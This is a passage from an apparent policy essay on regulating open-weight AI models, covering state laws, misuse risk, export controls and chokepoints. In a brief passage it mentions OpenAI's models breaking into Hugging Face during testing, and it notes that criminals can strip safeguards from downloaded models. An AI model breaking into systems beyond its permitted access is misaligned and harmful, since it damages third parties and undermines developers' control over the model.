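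These rules protect government systems from hidden behaviour in models whose training nobody outside China has inspected. They do less to protect secrets, because a model running on an agency's own isolated machines can't send data to China. They have almost no effect on criminals. Zhou expects some government suppliers to use fewer Chinese models even where the rules allow them, because keeping two versions of a product is expensive.

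### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. None of these laws forbids developers to publish weights, and none appears to exempt open-weight models the way the European Union's AI Act does.

Under the California law, a developer deploys a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes offering the weights for download. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask whether a developer had considered, before publishing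 a model, that attackers might fine-tune it.

The California law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Large mixture-of-experts models can easily stay below the California threshold. Muse Spark Open would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training to reach it. Even at their full rated speed, the chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would have done only half that many operations. Meta may be subject to the law because of its larger closed models, but the law's duties would probably not extend to Muse Spark Open.

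In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of a bill. Axios reports that the version Anthropic backed would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. The version OpenAI backed includes neither provision.

### Irreversible misuse

The industry signatories and Amodei agree that nobody can withdraw published weights, but they disagree about what follows from this. Delaying an irreversible release makes sense if

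chance that more testing finds a serious danger × harm avoided > benefits lost during the delay

Suppose an extra month of testing before release costs users $10 million in lost benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a danger serious enough to stop the release. The delay is worthwhile if stopping the release would avoid more than $1 billion in harm. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, but for a model near the frontier the possible harm is large and a month is short, so the case for testing before release is strong.

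The case for a permanent American restriction is weaker. If a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model four months later, the restriction prevents at most four months of misuse. As long as the best Chinese open-weight models remain ahead of the American ones, attackers usually lose little when an American developer withholds a weaker model.

Biology might be an exception. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences take years to organise. A single attack could then outweigh all the benefits of early publication. He presents this as a possibility to test, and rejects the industry letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that access can help defenders, but one investigation isn't enough to show which side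 gains more.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned about open models with strong hacking abilities. The tests of GLM-5.3 support him on what such models can do, but there is still little evidence of what criminals have done with them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells vetted security teams access to the same kind of ability that is available for free in an open-weight model. It also published gpt-oss after judging it to be below the company's danger threshold, so Brockman's warning is consistent with OpenAI's practice if it applies only to models above that threshold.

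The breach of Hugging Face is awkward for OpenAI because its own models broke in, and their weights were private. Keeping weights private doesn't protect anyone from mistakes the developer makes while testing a model.

### Concentration of power

The industry letter warns that reliance on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". According to the Axios report, major AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open-source models every few months. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, likewise sees the dispute as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do.

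Open weights spread control over how people use AI, because neither a developer nor a government can switch off a downloaded model. Competition among hosts also keeps prices down, because any host can offer a model with a permissive licence.

But open weights do much less to spread the power to make frontier models, because making one still takes thousands of chips. Users of Muse Spark Open will get a successor only if Meta decides to publish one. Most customers also need to rent hardware, so instead of depending on OpenAI or Anthropic, they depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which signed the letter. Only organisations with their own chips and staff avoid depending on either group.

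Sacks's argument is strongest against rules with high fixed costs. A testing programme that costs $5 million would take 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion development budget and half of a $10 million one. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would remove much of the problem. That exemption wouldn't help a young company like Reflection that is trying to reach the frontier. Public funding for the tests, or free tests by CAISI, would help such a company without leaving its model untested.

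### American influence

Another argument for open weights is that people abroad will build on somebody's models, and the United States would be better off if those models were American. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach with Huawei's sale of telecommunications equipment. Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the services around them, which creates dependence.

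The June export-control order against Anthropic made American suppliers look less reliable. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 within days and promoted it as a model that any company could run regardless of borders, according to the legal site Lawfare. At about the same time, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

Rio's choice is evidence of Chinese influence but not of control, because the city depends on China only for improved versions of the model and any services it buys there. The same limits apply to American models, so publishing Muse Spark Open gives Washington less power over foreign users than a hosted service would.

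Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. The comparison works for price and competition, since businesses that lost Kimi K3 might have to pay more for a closed model. It works less well for safety, because a criminal can copy a model for free, remove its safeguards and share it with others, which isn't possible with a car. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research".

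The argument about influence supports publishing good American models but doesn't require publishing dangerous ones. An American developer could compete by matching the best Chinese open-weight model without going much beyond it. Reflection's Beam (501 billion total parameters, 23 billion active) and Meta's Muse Spark Open both fit that pattern.

### Investment

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the AI Action Plan, has claimed that open weights reduce investment. For example, a developer that spent $1 billion on a closed model and earned $150 million a month above its running costs would need nearly seven months to recover its money. Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months, so a free model could match the developer's and end those earnings before then. Investors who expected this would put less money into the next model.

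The loss is smaller than this example suggests. Many customers stay with a closed model for its service, safeguards or better performance on their tasks. Developers also replace their models every few months, which cuts the earnings of the old ones anyway. As Mensch has pointed out, other AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and they did so while open-weight models were improving quickly. They might have raised more otherwise, but a large effect is hard to believe.

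Open weights also attract investment to other businesses. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, for example, and hosts and start-ups raise money to build on models they didn't train. Ball could be right that developers of closed models receive less investment but wrong that the industry as a whole does. His claim favours OpenAI and Anthropic, whose investors would gain from a longer lead, while Nvidia benefits from the opposite view. Even if total investment did fall, people who think AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up might welcome the drop.

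### What a ban or an export control could reach

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Several American companies and agencies could be such chokepoints.

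| Measure | Whom it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | American developers, and foreign ones that do business in the United States | Other foreign developers; models already published |
| Ban on distributing weights | Hugging Face and other American sites | Foreign sites, private file sharing and existing copies |
| Rules for cloud companies | Customers who rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Private servers, desktop computers and foreign clouds |
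| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Export control on weights | Unpublished weights and perhaps hosted models | Weights that anyone can download |
| Export control on chips | Developers abroad who want to train new models | Existing models on chips that people already own |

The June order shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before foreigners could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) says the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the law remains unsettled on whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's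 prompt.

American export rules generally exclude information that is already public, so Congress or the Commerce Department would have to change them to cover published weights. Just Security notes that several American AI policies have left out open-source models, and argues that export controls would not fully contain these models and would reduce American influence. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, adds that controls on digital goods have historically worked far worse than controls on physical ones.

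Developers might also challenge a ban in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is harder to make for weights because people can't read ideas in them as they can in source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

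Tech Policy Press makes the best case that a ban could still work. It argues that bad actors usually need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law applies to both. A ban can be useful without stopping everyone, just as gun laws reduce deaths without disarming every criminal. This argument is convincing for casual users, who would struggle to find and run a trillion-parameter model without those companies, but much less so for a capable group, which could use a foreign site and its own hardware. A ban on a popular model would also hurt hospitals, universities and security teams most, because they obey the law.

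Chip controls avoid the problem of copying, because chips can't be downloaded. But they work slowly, and Chinese companies have evaded them by smuggling chips, as Amodei complains. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, doubts that export controls can still determine which country leads in AI.

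So the United States can stop its own developers from publishing models, but it can only make Chinese models less convenient to use. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, which would endanger it too. The Chinese government may also restrict models for its own reasons. Uren reported in July that it was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, which could stop developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI from publishing their next models abroad.
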